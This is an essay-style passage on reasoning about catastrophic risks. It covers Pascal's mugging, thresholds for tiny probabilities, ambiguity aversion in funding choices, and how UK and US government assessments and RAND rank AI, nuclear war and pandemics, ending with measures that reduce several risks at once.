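Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size, so a tiny, poorly supported probability can determine a decision if the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

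Some philosophers would avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he thought such a man would ignore. Bradley Monton defended ignoring small probabilities in 2019. But the result depends on how people divide up a risk. Under Buffon's limit, they would ignore ten routes with a 1 in 20,000 chance each if they considered them separately, but not if they considered the same routes together as one danger with a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

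Vredenburgh finds a similar difficulty with the precautionary principle, which is roughly that governments should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Releasing one slightly better AI model may add too little risk to matter. But if a thousand releases each add an independent 0.005% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is nearly 5%, and it is unclear from the principle whether governments should judge the releases separately or together.

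Refusing the mugger also has unwelcome implications, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you are certain to get one more good year of life. You could swap it for a 99% chance of a thousand good years, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of a million, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion. To avoid that result, you must either refuse a vastly larger prize at some point because its chance is slightly smaller, or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Hayden Wilkinson defended taking such gambles in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022).

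The problem is much less serious at 5%. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is enough to justify a large effort without counting future generations. At one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and the case for a large effort depends almost entirely on people who might live later. A 5% risk would also be above any sensible cutoff for ignoring small probabilities, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires.

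This reply works only if 5% is a reasonable estimate, rather than a number someone chose because it sounds modest. Even if the risk is 5%, an individual may have only a tiny chance of affecting it. A donor whose $1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction faces something like the mugger's offer, whereas a government that could lower the risk from 5% to 4% has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing it.

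### Known and unknown odds

A probability can also be hard to estimate without being tiny. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. The two colours can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn, so these people seem to be avoiding unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a standard model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result within that range.

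Ambiguity aversion can favour spending on AI as well as on nuclear war and pandemics. Suppose the risk from nuclear war is 1%, the risk from AI is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, and a grant can cut either risk by a tenth.

| Grant goes to | Least risk the grant might remove | Most risk that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percentage points | 10.9% |
| AI | 0.01 percentage points | 10% |

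A funder who wants to be sure of making a difference should fund work on nuclear war, while one who wants the world to be as safe as possible if the worst estimate is right should fund work on AI. Greaves and three colleagues warn against the first aim in *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, because cautious people who all want to make a difference can together leave the world worse off than it needed to be. Lara Buchak argued in 2023 that ambiguity aversion can be a reason to divide money among several causes.

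Others, including the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, think ambiguity aversion is irrational, partly because it can lead people to turn down free information. A funder who agrees would use a single best estimate, but the range from 0.1% to 10% doesn't determine one. Its midpoint is about 5%, which favours the AI grant, but its geometric mean is 1%, which makes the two grants equally good.

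### How governments rank the dangers

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government gives a pandemic its highest impact score and a 5% to 25% chance in the next five years. Even at 5% every five years, the chance of at least one pandemic over a century would be 64%. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the register ranks pandemics and water supply failure as the most severe risks.

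The guide includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies among the most significant risks, but says that the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register. It classes AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage over many years. The government assesses 26 such risks by a different method in its *Chronic risks analysis*. In the register itself, AI matters mainly because it can worsen other dangers, such as cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new scenarios for attacks on data centres and water systems have impact scores that allow for up to 200 deaths.

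This doesn't mean that British officials compared the chances of extinction and put AI last. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. The register deliberately leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and its top impact score covers both a water failure and a pandemic, so the score doesn't distinguish a national emergency from human extinction. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, ministers say that biological risks "pose an existential threat to our way of life", but they are referring to disruption like that of COVID-19, which is not what Bostrom means by existential.

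American intelligence agencies rank the dangers differently in their annual threat assessment, which focuses on the next year (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Their top concerns at home are organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. They treat AI largely as a contest with China for leadership and include brief warnings about keeping humans in control. The assessment's table of contents has no heading for pandemics.

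RAND's 2024 assessment looked 30 years ahead. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), RAND's newsletter about it, reports that the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics all appear to be growing, although the risk from AI is too uncertain for anyone to say by how much. AI is therefore more prominent in assessments that look further ahead, as we would expect if most of its danger lies in systems that nobody has built yet.

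### Measures that serve more than one danger

Money spent on one of the three dangers can sometimes reduce another as well. Barak recommends early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, which would help against both natural pandemics and pathogens designed with AI. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer had help from a chatbot.

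Nuclear safeguards can also reduce risks from AI. Giving leaders more time to check an alarm protects against false alarms caused by a faulty chip or by an AI that fakes an attack. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* argues that governments can't address weapons of mass destruction and military AI "in isolated silos".

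Worrying about one danger may not take much attention from another. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They find no evidence that such talk caused the recent rise in AI investment, and point out that more investment could support work on both present and future problems. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their argument concerns present AI harms rather than nuclear war or pandemics, and governments still have to divide limited budgets.

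Some measures reduce more than one of these risks, but others address only one. For example, a vaccine stockpile does nothing to prevent a gradual takeover by AI, and safer nuclear command systems won't stop a cult from releasing a virus. Even a measure that helps with two dangers may not be the best use of money for either.

Governments may still spend too little on measures that reduce more than one risk. Suppose a virus-detection network would cost £100 million and be worth £60 million each to the offices responsible for AI and for pandemics. Neither office would pay for it alone, although the combined benefit exceeds the cost. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that a parliamentary committee criticised British plans for too often treating risks separately, and recommended a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience. A minister with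 one budget for both dangers would have reason to buy the network.
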